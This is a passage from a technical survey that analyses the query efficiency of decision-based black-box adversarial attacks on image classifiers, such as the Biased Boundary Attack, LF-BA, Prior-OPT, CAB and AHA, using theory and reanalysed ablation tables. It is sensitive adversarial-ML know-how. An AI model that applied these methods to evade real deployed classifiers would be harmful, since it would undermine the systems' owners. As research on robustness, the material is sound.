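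On a fixed flat boundary, $cD$ is constant, so halving the distance doubles $c$, and every candidate then needs twice the alignment. The remaining steps therefore get harder as the attack gets closer, even though the boundary is flat. Chen, Jordan and Wainwright (2019) use the same cosine to measure convergence in *HopSkipJumpAttack*. It equals 1 only where no small move along the boundary shortens the perturbation, and they prove that a version of their algorithm with access to the gradient drives it to 1.

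The cost rises quickly when the step sizes stay fixed. If $c/s$ rises from 0.03 to 0.06 over the roughly 350 accepted steps that halve the distance, the formula predicts the following totals:

| Proposal | Queries to halve the distance |
|---|---|
| All 268,203 dimensions | 5,900 |
| 64 times fewer, ρ = 1/4 | 970 |
| 64 times fewer, ρ = 1 | 810 |

The biased walks take six to seven times fewer queries than the unbiased ones, although their acceptance rate at the start is less than three times as high. Most of the difference in queries arises towards the end of the stretch, when unbiased candidates are rarely accepted.

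Smaller steps help, but only if the ratio between them changes. The required alignment is

$$\tau = \frac{c}{s}\left(\frac{\varepsilon}{\delta} + \frac{\delta}{2}\right).$$

If the attacker shrinks ε and δ by the same factor, the first term in the bracket stays at 0.04 and only the second falls. At $c/s = 0.1$, acceptance without a prior then rises from 0.04% to at most about 2%. If the attacker shrinks ε faster than δ, acceptance can approach 50%, which is a reason to adjust the two separately, as Brendel and colleagues do.

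Suppose instead that the attacker always picks the best step sizes. Setting $\delta = \sqrt{2\varepsilon}$ and maximising the expected progress, $\varepsilon P$, gives a relative reduction in distance per query of about

$$0.083\;\frac{\rho\, s^2}{m\, c^2},$$

with about 12% of candidates accepted. Since $c = h/D$, where $h$ is the smallest possible distance, adding this up over the run gives a total of roughly

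$$6\,\frac{m}{\rho}\left(\frac{h}{D}\right)^2$$

queries to come within distance $D$ of the original from far away, as long as $c$ is small and ρ stays constant. Reaching half that distance takes four times as many. For an unbiased walk on the example image, getting to ten times the minimum distance takes about 16,000 queries.

In this ideal case, a prior divides the number of queries by $\rho N/m$, which is 64 for the subspace that holds all of $t$ and 16 for the one that holds a quarter of it. The BBA cannot achieve this full reduction because its steps never grow beyond their starting values and symmetric noise never gets more than half of its candidates accepted. Where unbiased noise already succeeds 16% of the time, any symmetric prior can gain at most a factor of about three with those steps.

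### What a surrogate gradient should do

A surrogate gradient is not symmetric, so it can push acceptance above 50%. Let α be the alignment between $\eta_{PG}$, the sideways part of the surrogate's gradient, and the ideal direction $t$. At weight $w$, every candidate has a component of length $\beta = w/\sqrt{(1-w)^2 + w^2}$ along $\eta_{PG}$. If the noise covers all dimensions, the acceptance probability becomes

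$$P \approx \Phi\!\left(\frac{(\beta\alpha - \tau)\,\sqrt{N}}{\sqrt{1-\beta^2}}\right).$$

The random part of the alignment is only about $1/\sqrt{N}$, while the surrogate contributes the fixed amount βα. With the numbers of the worked example, acceptance is as follows:

| Alignment α | $w = 0.01$ | $w = 0.1$ | $w = 0.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 31% | nearly 100% | nearly 100% |
| 0.01 | 17% | 33% | nearly 100% |
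| 0 | 16% | 15% | 8% |
| −0.01 | 14% | 6% | practically 0 |
| −0.1 | 6% | practically 0 | practically 0 |

Even a very weak alignment of 0.01, which corresponds to an angle of more than 89 degrees, would make nearly every candidate succeed at $w = 0.5$. An alignment of $-0.01$ would make nearly every candidate fail.

Surrogates do not reliably have even a small positive alignment; if they did, the BBA would hardly need its other priors. The surrogate was the weakest of the three priors in the ImageNet test of Brunner and colleagues, and in Brunner's later runs a weight of 0.1 did worse than no surrogate at all. Under the formula, the second result cannot occur if the alignment is clearly positive throughout. Brunner and colleagues attribute it to a weak surrogate, which performed poorly in a direct transfer attack. They also show an image of a cello, to be classified as a black stork, on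 which using the surrogate alone seems to do harm. They warn that without some transferability the gradient points in a "bogus direction" and a high $w$ reduces efficiency.

The table suggests that the sign of α matters more than its size, although a weak surrogate would explain a small α. *Subspace Attack* (2019), which searches along the gradients of several reference models, reports that a single reference model's gradient is normally not well aligned with the victim's. The alignment can also change during a run, as the walk moves to parts of the boundary where the surrogate and the victim differ.

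Wrong signs do disproportionate damage because the failures are correlated. After a rejection the walk stays where it is, so the surrogate's gradient stays the same and pushes the next candidate the wrong way too. Suppose α is 0.1 at some positions and −0.1 at others. At $w = 0.01$, an accepted step takes about 3 queries where α is positive and about 16 where it is negative, compared with 6.4 without a surrogate. α therefore has to be positive at about three quarters of the positions for the surrogate to match the average without one. At $w = 0.1$, a single position with negative α could use up the whole query budget.

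Shrinking the steps after failures, as the BBA does, doesn't solve this problem because it lowers the required alignment τ but leaves βα negative. At $w = 0.1$ and α = −0.1, even infinitely small steps would succeed only a few times in a billion. Lowering the weight after repeated rejections would help, as would using a query to test the sign.

Curvature may also reduce the gain. If the boundary bends towards the adversarial side with radius $R$, a sideways step must gain an extra depth of $\delta^2 D/(2R)$, as a fraction of $D$. In the worked example, a radius of 33 times the current distance is enough to cut unbiased acceptance from 16% to 8%. Random noise spreads each step over all dimensions, which averages out their curvature, whereas a step weighted heavily towards one gradient is exposed to the full curvature in that direction. A gradient computed at one point also becomes less accurate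 as the step gets longer. Whether this matters in practice depends on how strongly real boundaries bend along surrogate gradients, which success rates alone do not measure.

### Measuring the weight instead of setting it

Ma and colleagues object that the BBA's weight on the prior is set empirically, without theoretical support, and that nothing corrects it when the prior deviates far from the true gradient. In their own runs of the BBA, they fix this weight at 0.3. They propose instead measuring how useful each surrogate gradient is and weighting it accordingly.

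Ray search, a different kind of attack, uses gradient descent to look for the direction θ from the original image along which the distance $g(\theta)$ to the adversarial region is smallest. For a flat boundary, the gradient of $g$ points along $-t$, so an estimate of this gradient provides the same information that the random walk needs.

Their baseline, Sign-OPT, draws $q$ random directions $u_i$ at right angles to one another. It tilts the ray slightly towards each one and submits the image at the old distance. The label shows whether $g$ has increased or decreased, and the estimate adds up the directions with the corresponding signs:

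$$\mathbf{v} = \sum_{i=1}^{q} \operatorname{sign}\big(g(\theta + \sigma u_i) - g(\theta)\big)\,u_i,$$

where σ is a small number. Let γ be the cosine between the estimate and the true gradient, and $d$ the number of dimensions. Ma and colleagues prove that

$$\mathbb{E}[\gamma] = \sqrt{q}\;\frac{\Gamma(d/2)}{\Gamma\!\left(\frac{d+1}{2}\right)\sqrt{\pi}} \approx \sqrt{\frac{2q}{\pi d}}, \qquad \mathbb{E}[\gamma^2] = \frac{1 + 2(q-1)/\pi}{d},$$

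where Γ is the gamma function. On a 224 × 224 colour image, 200 queries buy an expected cosine of only 0.029.

Prior-Sign-OPT replaces $s$ of the random directions with surrogate gradients, where $s$ now counts the priors. It treats them in the same way, with one query and one sign each. Let $\alpha_i$ be the cosine between the $i$-th prior and the true gradient, and let $A = \alpha_1^2 + \dots + \alpha_s^2$. For $s \ll d$, the theorem gives approximately

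$$\mathbb{E}[\gamma] \approx \frac{|\alpha_1| + \dots + |\alpha_s|}{\sqrt{q}} + \frac{q-s}{\sqrt{q}}\,\sqrt{\frac{2(1-A)}{\pi d}}.$$

The method's weakness is that it uses only signs, so an excellent prior gets no more weight than a random vector. With $d = 3{,}072$, $q = 200$ and one prior, the method beats Sign-OPT only when $|\alpha|$ is between about 0.014 and 0.611. A perfect prior would give a cosine of $1/\sqrt{200} \approx 0.07$, compared with 0.20 for no prior.

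Prior-OPT fixes this by measuring the slope of $g$ along each prior. It first combines the random directions into one vector by their signs, as Sign-OPT does, and then measures the slope along that vector too. Each slope becomes the weight of its direction. Finding the slopes takes a binary search for every prior and one more for the combined vector, each with several queries. The second moment of the cosine is then

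$$\mathbb{E}[\gamma^2] = A + (1-A)\,\frac{1 + 2(q-s-1)/\pi}{d-s}.$$

For $d = 150{,}528$, $q = 200$ and one prior, the formulas give these expected cosines:

| Prior's cosine, $\lvert\alpha\rvert$ | Sign-OPT | Prior-Sign-OPT | Prior-OPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.029 | 0.029 | 0.029 |
| 0.01 | 0.029 | 0.030 | 0.031 |
| 0.1 | 0.029 | 0.036 | 0.104 |
| 0.5 | 0.029 | 0.060 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.029 | 0.071 | 1 |

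When $q$ is much smaller than $d$, Prior-OPT has a larger second moment than Sign-OPT if

$$A > \frac{2s}{\pi d}$$

approximately. For one prior on this image size, $|\alpha|$ has to exceed about 0.002, the average for a random vector. This closely resembles the break-even condition for subspaces: a prior has to contribute more than the random direction whose place it takes.

Only the square of α appears, so a prior that points the wrong way is as useful as one that points the right way. When the prior points the wrong way, the measured slope is negative and the attack reverses the direction. The BBA cannot do this because its weight on the prior is always positive.

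The random directions still guarantee a minimum accuracy when every $\alpha_i$ is zero. Without them, the estimate can be arbitrarily bad. Ma and colleagues confirmed this with a prior-only version, which resembles the BBA at $w = 1$. It soon stopped improving in targeted attacks on a vision transformer.

The second moment also affects how fast the search converges. *Improving the Convergence Rate of Ray Search Optimization for Query-Efficient Hard-Label Attacks* (Xu, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) uses the Sign-OPT formula to rescale the estimate so that it equals the true gradient on average. Combined with momentum, this gives a convergence rate of $O(1/T^2)$ after $T$ iterations under standard assumptions.

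None of these theorems gives the right $w$ for a random walk. They assume that $g$ is differentiable and that σ is small enough for the slope of $g$ to determine every sign, and they describe the accuracy of an estimate built from many queries. The Boundary Attack builds no such estimate and makes almost no use of rejected candidates. Chen and colleagues identify these discarded perturbations as one source of its inefficiency, and their own attack uses its rejected perturbations to help estimate the gradient. A random walk could adopt this idea with few extra queries, since one query on a small step along the surrogate gradient would usually reveal the sign of α.

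## Ablation experiments: what each prior saves

Researchers have tested how well each prior suits real decision boundaries by running the same attack with and without it.

### Every combination of three priors

Brunner and colleagues ran their attack with all eight combinations of Perlin noise, region mask and surrogate gradient. Each run consisted of targeted attacks on the same 1,000 ImageNet images, with a random target class fixed for each image and a budget of 15,000 queries. The attacked model was Inception-v3, and the surrogate was Inception-ResNet-v2, which has a different architecture and was not adversarially trained.

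All eight runs used the same starting images, step sizes and step rule, and made one query per iteration. Any difference between two runs therefore comes from the proposal distribution or chance. With 1,000 images, the standard error of each success rate is about 1.5 percentage points.

| Active priors | Success at 15,000 queries | Queries to reach 33% | Saving factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33% | 15,000 | 1 |
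| Surrogate | 38% | 12,200 | 1.2 |
| Mask | 44% | 9,200 | 1.6 |
| Perlin | 57% | 5,600 | 2.7 |
| Perlin + mask | 80% | 3,500 | 4.3 |
| All three | 85% | 3,000 | 5.0 |

The last two columns are this report's estimates, calculated by linear interpolation between the paper's published success rates. The saving factor is the number of queries the unbiased attack needs to reach a 33% success rate divided by the number the biased attack needs.

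For each prior, four pairs of runs differ only in whether they use it. Averaged over those pairs, Perlin noise adds about 30 percentage points to the success rate, the mask about 18 and the surrogate about 5. These averages are also calculated from the published rates.

Perlin noise seems to work better with the mask than without it. It adds 24 points on its own and 36 when the mask is active. If the two effects were additive, the combination would reach 68% instead of 80%.

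The saving factors are consistent with a simpler explanation, in which neither prior strengthens the other. Perlin noise divides the number of queries by about 2.7 and the mask by about 1.6. Multiplying these factors gives 4.4, close to the observed 4.3 for both priors together. The extra 12 points can arise just because a faster walk brings many more images below the distance threshold before the budget runs out.

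A factor of 2.7 is well below the six or seven in the flat-boundary example, which assumed that a subspace 64 times smaller held at least a quarter of the normal's sideways part. Brunner and colleagues used Perlin noise with a frequency of 20 on ImageNet, which restricts the search even more, so it probably captures less of the normal, at least late in a run.

### A repeat with retuned settings

Brunner later repeated the experiment on 200 images, with a Perlin frequency of 32 and a surrogate weight of 0.001. The target, the surrogate architecture, the distance threshold and the budget stayed the same.

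| Perlin | Mask | Surrogate | 500 | 1,000 | 2,500 | 5,000 | 10,000 | 15,000 | Median queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| – | – | – | 2% | 3% | 11% | 17% | 28% | 35% | ≈25,357 |
| – | – | yes | 4% | 8% | 14% | 23% | 39% | 49% | ≈15,789 |
| – | yes | – | 3% | 5% | 14% | 28% | 39% | 54% | 13,914 |
| – | yes | yes | 4% | 8% | 15% | 32% | 53% | 62% | 9,375 |
| yes | – | – | 3% | 8% | 19% | 39% | 59% | 70% | 7,649 |
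| yes | – | yes | 5% | 11% | 27% | 46% | 70% | 83% | 5,544 |
| yes | yes | – | 3% | 8% | 28% | 53% | 76% | 86% | 4,751 |
| yes | yes | yes | 5% | 13% | 34% | 65% | 85% | 94% | 3,906 |

The percentages are success rates at each number of queries. The median includes images on which the attack had not yet succeeded. Where fewer than half had succeeded by 15,000 queries, Brunner extended the success curve in a straight line from its last 5,000 queries. Success curves tend to flatten, so the true medians are probably higher. Even on this estimate, the three priors together reduce the median by 85%.

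Adding any prior to any combination raised the success rate at 15,000 queries by at least 8 percentage points. The average gain was 33 points for Perlin noise, 15 for the mask and 11 for the surrogate, the same ranking as before. By interpolation, reaching the unbiased attack's success rate of 35% takes 3.3 times fewer queries with Perlin noise, 1.8 times fewer with the mask, 1.7 times fewer with the surrogate and 5.8 times fewer with all three.

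This time, the savings from Perlin noise and the mask overlap somewhat. Together they save a factor of 4.7, while their separate factors multiply to about 6. The finer noise may be one reason, since masking adds sharp detail to each step, and noise with a lattice frequency of 32 already has more of it than noise with a frequency of 20. Much of the change could also be due to chance, because the standard error of each success rate is about 3 points with 200 images.

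Retuning helped the surrogate most, roughly doubling its average effect. At a weight of 0.001, the fixed push along the surrogate's gradient is only about half as large as the typical component of random noise in that direction. Such a small push can raise the success rate from 35% to 49% only if the surrogate's gradient agrees well with the target's at many positions.

The choice of surrogate also seems to matter. An earlier version of the paper by Brunner and colleagues used an adversarially trained surrogate with a weight of 0.5. Adding it to Perlin noise raised success at 15,000 queries from 40% to 63%, a much larger gain than the ordinary surrogate brought in the final version. The surrogate may not be the only cause, because Perlin noise alone reached 57% in the final version, which suggests that other settings changed too.

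None of the priors makes a targeted attack on ImageNet likely to succeed within a few hundred queries. Even with all three, Brunner's attack had succeeded on 5% of images after 500 queries. A few of those successes required no search because the data set contained a picture of the target class that was already within the distance threshold.

### Images on which a prior hurt

A prior can help on average without helping on every image. Brunner and colleagues give the final L2 distance after 15,000 iterations for three images under all eight combinations. A distance below 25.89 counts as a success.

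| Active priors | Snowplough → retriever | Goose → lipstick | Cello → black stork |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.10 | 42.36 | 47.36 |
| Surrogate | 21.73 | 40.51 | 57.74 |
| Mask | 13.19 | 42.69 | 40.10 |
| Mask + surrogate | 12.40 | 41.69 | 41.84 |
| Perlin | 20.40 | 34.92 | 12.20 |
| Perlin + surrogate | 17.89 | 35.19 | 11.46 |
| Perlin + mask | 8.79 | 12.37 | 8.56 |
| All three | 8.28 | 10.54 | 5.90 |

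The surrogate hurts most clearly on the cello image, where using it alone leaves the perturbation 22% longer than using no prior. It also hurts slightly when added to the mask. But it helps when Perlin noise is active, and the best overall result uses the surrogate. A walk with smooth noise passes through different images, so it may avoid the positions where the surrogate's gradient points the wrong way.

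On the goose image, the mask alone does not help. Perlin noise alone shortens the perturbation by about a sixth, which is not enough for the attack to succeed. Using both shortens it by 71%. Multiplying the priors' individual saving factors fits the average results, but it need not hold for a single image, where two priors may be useful only together.

The mask works best in the snowplough example. Brunner and colleagues explain that the starting image and the original have similar backgrounds, so the mask can concentrate the search on the part that differs.

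Differences of about one unit, such as the slight harm from the mask on the goose image, could easily be chance, because the walk is random and a second run with the same settings would end at a somewhat different distance. The harm on the cello image is ten times larger, but a single run cannot show how often a surrogate causes such harm.

### Low-frequency sampling and the factor of four

Guo and colleagues measured how many queries low-frequency cosine noise saves in an easier setting, untargeted attacks on ResNet-50. Among successful runs, the median fell from 4,020 queries with Gaussian noise to 1,128 with LF-BA, a factor of 3.6. They also compared the two at a stricter L2 distance of 6.98, the average that the early ray-search method Opt-attack had reached. At that distance, the mean fell from 14,217 queries to 2,926, a factor of 4.9.

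LF-BA needs roughly a quarter of the queries that the Gaussian baseline does, but part of that reduction comes from using one query per iteration instead of two. Comparing iterations instead of queries removes that part.

| | Gaussian baseline | LF-BA | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median queries | 4,020 | 1,128 | 3.6 |
| Median iterations | 2,010 | 1,128 | 1.8 |
| Mean queries at the stricter distance | 14,217 | 2,926 | 4.9 |
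| Mean iterations at the stricter distance | 7,109 | 2,926 | 2.4 |

A Gaussian walk can also drop the extra query, as Brunner and colleagues do in their unbiased runs. Measured by the median, the gain per iteration is a factor of about 1.8, and the rest of the 3.6-fold gain comes from halving the number of queries per iteration.

Even the factor of 1.8 may not be due to the noise alone, because fixing δ at 0.2 also changes how far the walk moves. An earlier version of the paper by Guo and colleagues tested the Gaussian walk with two initial values of δ. After 4,000 iterations, its average squared error was 0.00179 when δ started at 0.01 and 0.00221 when it started at 0.2, compared with 0.00053 for LF-BA. The larger initial step made the Gaussian walk slightly worse, which suggests that step size does not explain LF-BA's advantage. The check is incomplete, however, because the Gaussian walk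 kept adapting δ. A Gaussian run with δ fixed at 0.2 and one query per iteration would separate the effect of the noise from that of the step size.

The comparison also makes the noise look less useful than it is, because the medians cover only successful runs and a weaker attack tends to succeed only on the easier images. If one attack succeeds on 60% of images and another on 90%, the median successful run is at the 30th percentile of all images for the first attack and the 45th for the second, so the better attack is judged on harder images.

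The earlier targeted experiment by Brunner and colleagues shows how large this distortion can be. Perlin noise reduced the median number of queries in successful runs from 6,263 to 5,541, a factor of only 1.1, but it also raised the success rate from 31% to 40%. By interpolation, the attack with Perlin noise reached the unbiased attack's 31% success rate after about 9,400 queries instead of 15,000, a factor of 1.6.

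LF-BA's advantage is much larger when the attacks are compared at equal success. In the earlier version of their paper, Guo and colleagues report that the Gaussian walk succeeded on 61% of 1,000 images after 8,000 queries. LF-BA reached the same rate with 700 queries, 11 times fewer, and with nearly 6 times fewer iterations. In the final version, LF-BA needs fewer than 3,000 queries to match the baseline's result after 30,000.

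The gain per iteration is therefore between about 2 and 6, depending on the statistic. The lower figure probably understates the effect of the noise because it excludes images on which the Gaussian walk fails. The higher figure is sensitive to the query budget, since a baseline that has almost stopped improving uses many queries for its last few successes.

### The cost of choosing r

The query count that Guo and colleagues report also depends on how they count the queries used by Hyperband, which chooses the frequency ratio r by running walks at four ratios in parallel. With one walk per ratio, the attack uses 2,000 queries before it first drops a ratio, but the median successful run took only 1,128.

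If that count includes all four walks, half of the successful attacks finished well before Hyperband had eliminated any of them. At the median, each walk had used about 280 queries. In effect, the attack ran four walks side by side and stopped when one succeeded. An attacker who already knew the best ratio for the image would have needed about a quarter of the queries.

If the count includes only the successful walk, the attack used many more queries than reported. A walk that succeeds at iteration 1,128 has gone through two rounds of elimination, so the total is 2,000 + 1,000 + 128 = 3,128 queries. The reduction in queries relative to the Gaussian baseline would then be a factor of 1.3 instead of 3.6. However, Guo and colleagues describe a procedure that continues until the total number of model queries reaches the budget, which suggests that the count includes every walk.

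Guo and colleagues also plot the attack's progress with r fixed. Brunner reports detailed figures for a similar choice in tests of Perlin noise, which use the same 200 images as the ablation and no other prior. The dimensions in the table are upper limits calculated from the lattice size.

| Perlin frequency | Dimensions, at most | 1,000 queries | 5,000 queries | 15,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
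| 1 | 24 | 3% | 3% | 4% |
| 2 | 54 | 4% | 4% | 5% |
| 4 | 150 | 5% | 9% | 10% |
| 8 | 486 | 6% | 17% | 25% |
| 16 | 1,734 | 8% | 26% | 44% |
| 32 | 6,534 | 8% | 39% | 70% |
| 64 | 25,350 | 6% | 35% | 67% |
| 128 | 99,846 | 5% | 23% | 49% |
| Gaussian noise | 268,203 | 3% | 17% | 35% |

Smoother noise helps only up to a point. At a frequency of 8, the attack is slightly ahead of Gaussian noise after 1,000 queries, level with it after 5,000 and 10 points behind after 15,000. This is consistent with a restricted search, in which the walk gradually uses up the useful directions. At a frequency of 1, almost all the successes come from images that started close to the target class.

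Frequencies of 32 and 64 perform almost equally well, with medians of 7,649 and 7,668 queries, although 64 allows nearly four times as many dimensions. An attacker therefore doesn't need the exact optimum, and a frequency that is too high is safer than one that is too low. The frequency of 20 in the 1,000-image experiment lies between 16 and 32, where success rises steeply. That could explain much of the gap between the 57% Perlin noise achieved there and its 70% after retuning.

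Brunner also tried drawing a new frequency for every step. In one version, the frequency is 2 raised to an exponent drawn uniformly between 0 and 7, so about 43% of the steps use a frequency below 8. Attacks that use only such coarse noise get stuck, but the mixture succeeded on 62% of images, nearly double the unbiased success rate. The attacker does not need to know the best frequency to use it.

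A second version concentrates the draws around a frequency of 32. It reached 74% and reduced the median to 5,427 queries, better than any single frequency. However, Brunner chose this distribution after seeing the results on the same images, and warns that it is probably overfitted to the classifier or the data.

### Perlin noise and cosine noise in the same test

The savings reported in the two studies do not show which kind of noise is better. Perlin noise reduced the number of queries by a factor of about 3 in targeted attacks that started from photographs of the target class. LF-BA reduced it by a factor of 3.6 in untargeted attacks that started from random noise, on another classifier and with a different distance limit. LF-BA also chose its frequency separately for each image and was compared with a baseline that used twice as many queries per iteration. Any of these differences could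 affect the savings more than the kind of noise does.

In the earlier version of their paper, Brunner and colleagues compared attacks directly. They ran untargeted attacks on Inception-v3 with 1,000 images and the same limit on mean squared error that Guo and colleagues used. All the attacks started from the closest photograph of another class.

| Attack | 250 queries | 500 | 1,000 | 2,000 | 4,000 |
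|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 38% | 46% | 49% | 52% | 53% |
| LF-BA | 41% | 45% | 53% | 64% | 70% |
| Perlin noise | 39% | 47% | 61% | 62% | 69% |
| Perlin noise + surrogate | 44% | 62% | 72% | 75% | 76% |

LF-BA and Perlin noise finish within one percentage point of each other. Perlin noise leads by 8 points at 1,000 queries, but that lead disappears by 2,000. Both finish far ahead of Gaussian noise, although neither is clearly better than Gaussian noise for the first 500 queries. The early difference is small partly because the starting image was so close to the original that even the unbiased walk succeeded on 38% of images within 250 queries.

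In this test, the factor by which each prior reduces the number of queries is unstable because the Gaussian curve is almost flat. LF-BA reaches 53%, the Gaussian walk's final value, after 1,000 queries instead of 4,000, a factor of 4. It reaches 52% after about 940 queries instead of 2,000, a factor of 2.1. For Perlin noise, the factors are 5.6 at 53% and 2.9 at 52%.

The surrogate helps much earlier than smooth noise does. Adding it to Perlin noise raises success from 47% to 62% at 500 queries, but by only 7 points at 4,000 queries. This experiment used the adversarially trained surrogate, so an ordinary model might not give the same early advantage.

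## Experiments with adaptive proposals, informed masks and better starting images

Perlin noise and low-frequency cosine waves rely on general knowledge about images, which the attacker has before the first query. Other attacks adapt the proposal distribution during the walk, using the current perturbation or the outcomes of past queries, or they start the walk from a better image. The papers on these attacks report large gains over the Boundary Attack and the BBA, but most of the attacks change several things at once.

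### Scaling the noise to the current perturbation

Shi, Han and Tian (2020), in *Polishing Decision-based Adversarial Noise with a Customized Sampling*, introduce an attack called Customized Adversarial Boundary (CAB). It changes the random walk in four ways:

1. The noise for each colour value has a standard deviation proportional to the current perturbation there, $\sigma_i \propto |z_i - x_i|$.
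2. Each step changes only the 20% of values with the largest perturbation.
3. The mean of the noise points away from the average of the directions that have failed since the last accepted step.
4. Both step sizes shrink by 1% after every accepted step.

The first change is equivalent to the BBA's difference mask, because multiplying Gaussian noise by $M = |z - x|$ gives exactly the same distribution. CAB is therefore the difference mask without Perlin noise, plus three additions.

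Shi, Han and Tian justify the rule by arguing that proportional noise maximises the expected shortening of the perturbation. Their two-dimensional example, a perturbation of (3, 1), contradicts this. If the attack discards steps that lengthen the perturbation, a random step of length 1 has an average component towards the original of 0.64 with equal variances and 0.80 with proportional noise, but putting all the noise on the first pixel would give 0.95. The argument also ignores the decision boundary, and the original Boundary Attack projects away the component towards the original, so the case for CAB has to rest on its experiments.

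In the main test, every attack had 300 queries and started from an adversarial example that a transfer attack had built on a surrogate model. The table averages the median L2 distances over the 12 ImageNet pairs in which the surrogate and target differ. The table includes the Evolutionary Attack from *Efficient Decision-based Black-box Adversarial Attacks on Face Recognition* (Dong, Su and colleagues, 2019). This earlier adaptive walk learns a variance for each coordinate from its accepted steps.

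| Attack | Median distance | Reduction from the start |
|---|---|---|
| Starting image | 4.36 | – |
| Boundary Attack | 3.98 | 9% |
| BBA with surrogate | 3.55 | 19% |
| Evolutionary Attack | 3.20 | 27% |
| CAB | 3.02 | 31% |

CAB finished 24% closer to the original image than the Boundary Attack and 15% closer than the BBA. It also outperformed the Boundary Attack from random starts on two data sets of small images, by 24% on MNIST and 19% on CIFAR-10.

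An ablation on the 64 × 64 images of Tiny ImageNet suggests that the variance rule accounts for most of the improvement. The rule reduced the median distance from 0.496 to 0.314, and all the changes together reduced it to 0.269. However, the ablation has no run with equal variances, and any random walk would have reduced the distance somewhat. In a similar run in the main test, the plain Boundary Attack reduced it from 0.510 to 0.384.

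The effects of individual components are even harder to separate in CAB's successor, the Customized Iteration and Sampling Attack (CISA). *Query-efficient Black-box Adversarial Attack with Customized Iteration and Sampling* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2022) keeps the customised noise but also builds the starting image with a new transfer attack, sets step sizes from an estimated distance to the boundary and relaxes the rule for accepting a step. *BlackboxBench* (Zheng, Yan and colleagues, 2023), an independent benchmark with 29 query-based attacks, ranks CISA first among the label-only attacks. CISA needs a surrogate model and many of its competitors do not, so the ranking is little evidence of how well the sampling rule works by itself.

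### Learning from accepted and rejected steps

A fixed prior helps from the first query, but learning a prior takes queries. The flat-boundary example from the theory section gives an idea of how much an attacker can learn from each query. At an acceptance rate of 16%, accepted samples have an average alignment with the ideal direction $t$ of +1.5 standard deviations, and rejected samples average −0.29. At an acceptance rate of 2%, the averages are about +2.4 and −0.05. The attacker therefore learns least from a rejection when the walk is making the least progress.

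CAB learns a mean only from rejected samples and clears its record of them after each accepted step. If the rejected samples came from unbiased noise, even an unlimited record would raise acceptance only from 16% to about 24%. A subspace that holds a quarter of the squared length of $t$ in 64 times fewer dimensions gives 40% acceptance immediately. In CAB's ablation, adding the record of rejections shortened the median perturbation by only 3% with fixed step sizes and 8% with shrinking ones, which is consistent with this estimate.

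The Adaptive History-driven Attack (AHA) of Li, Ji and colleagues (2021), in *Aha! Adaptive History-driven Attack for Decision-based Black-box Models*, learns from both outcomes. It draws each direction η from a Gaussian with mean μ, then updates the mean:

$$\mu \leftarrow \begin{cases}(1-\gamma)\,\mu + \gamma\,\eta & \text{if the candidate is adversarial,}\\ (1-\gamma)\,\mu - \gamma\,\eta & \text{if not,}\end{cases}$$

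with $\gamma = 0.01$. Older outcomes gradually fade, but the mean carries over from one accepted step to the next. This makes sense if the boundary is nearly flat, because a direction that worked at one position should then also work at the next.

AHA differs from the BBA in three other ways. It sets the source step by comparing the actual reduction in distance with the expected one, instead of counting successes. It accepts any adversarial candidate, even one further from the original. It draws its noise at a quarter of the resolution along each axis and enlarges it by interpolation. This acts as a fixed low-frequency prior and reduces the number of dimensions by a factor of 16.

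Li, Ji and colleagues ran targeted attacks on 100 pairs of ImageNet images with 20,000 queries each. They switched off the BBA's surrogate. The mean final distances were:

| Attack | ResNet-50 | Inception-v3 |
|---|---|---|
| BBA | 13.18 | 20.33 |
| Evolutionary Attack | 8.24 | 14.49 |
| AHA, full-resolution noise | 10.82 | 22.20 |
| AHA, quarter-resolution noise | 6.20 | 10.98 |
| AHA, low-frequency cosine noise | 6.52 | 10.79 |

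The standard AHA, which uses smooth, quarter-resolution noise, ends at about half the BBA's distance from the original image. Without the smooth noise, it ends 18% closer than the BBA on ResNet-50 and 9% further away on Inception-v3. Learning from history and the new step rule together therefore work about as well as the BBA's fixed priors, and most of AHA's lead depends on the smooth noise, which is also a fixed prior.

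Too much smoothing cancels the benefit. Applying both low-frequency restrictions at once gave a mean distance of 16.20 on ResNet-50, worse than applying neither. If the two restrictions compound, they leave only about 590 dimensions, and Brunner's Perlin runs stalled at a similar number of dimensions.

No run used smooth noise with μ fixed at zero, so the contribution of history by itself remains unclear. The closest test on ResNet-50 compares sources of history, with scores of 7.47 for accepted steps only, 6.95 for rejections only and 6.20 for both. Li, Ji and colleagues attribute the better result from rejections to their number, since fewer than 30% of queries succeeded. Under the flat-boundary model, however, accepted steps and rejections should nearly tie. The average alignment over all samples is zero, so the few strong signals from accepted steps and the many weak ones from rejections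 are equal in total size.

The mean distances also make the BBA look worse than it is on a typical image. On VGG-16, it met the distance limit of 12.27 on 70% of the images, but its mean was 15.14, so a minority of poor runs must have raised the average. AHA still has a clear lead in success rate, with 96% against 64% on ResNet-50 and 91% against 57% on Inception-v3.

The BBA did well early, and AHA overtook it after nearly 10,000 queries. We would expect this if the BBA benefits from prior information at the start while AHA has to gather information during the attack. But the BBA's step rule is known to waste samples beyond about 10,000 queries, so AHA could have overtaken it without any learning.

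*Towards Consistent and Efficient Decision-based Attacks* (Duwe, Münz and Hoos, 2026) adapts its proposals by sampling 23 candidates in each round and fitting a mean and a separate variance for every coordinate to the better ones. To find a starting image, the attack samples around the original image and widens the noise until one candidate is adversarial. It had the best average result in a comparison with four other attacks, including the Evolutionary Attack. The comparison did not include the Boundary Attack or the BBA, so it does not show how much the new attack would save over either.

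### Masks that test the model

The difference mask shows where two images differ, which need not be where the target model is sensitive. In *Black Box Explanation Guided Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks*, Jing, Meng and colleagues (2019) guide the random search with a black-box explanation, an estimate of what the target model relies on that requires no access to its internals. This is closer to the theoretically ideal mask. They report an efficiency gain of 64% over the Boundary Attack. That is a factor of 2.8 if it means 64% fewer queries, but 1.6 if it means 64% more progress per query, which is about what the difference mask achieved in the ablations. Any queries used to produce the explanation would also have to be counted.

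Patch-wise Adversarial Removal (PAR) tests regions directly. Shi, Han and colleagues (2021), in *Decision-based Black-box Attack Against Vision Transformers via Patch-wise Adversarial Removal*, designed it for vision transformers, networks that process an image as a grid of patches. It works as follows:

1. Start from an image with enough Gaussian noise to change the label, and divide the perturbation into patches of 56 × 56 pixels.
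2. Choose the untested patch with the largest perturbation, restore the original pixels there and query the model.
3. If the image is still adversarial, keep the change. Otherwise, put the noise back and mark the patch as sensitive.
4. When no patch is left to test, halve the patch size and repeat, down to 7 × 7 pixels.

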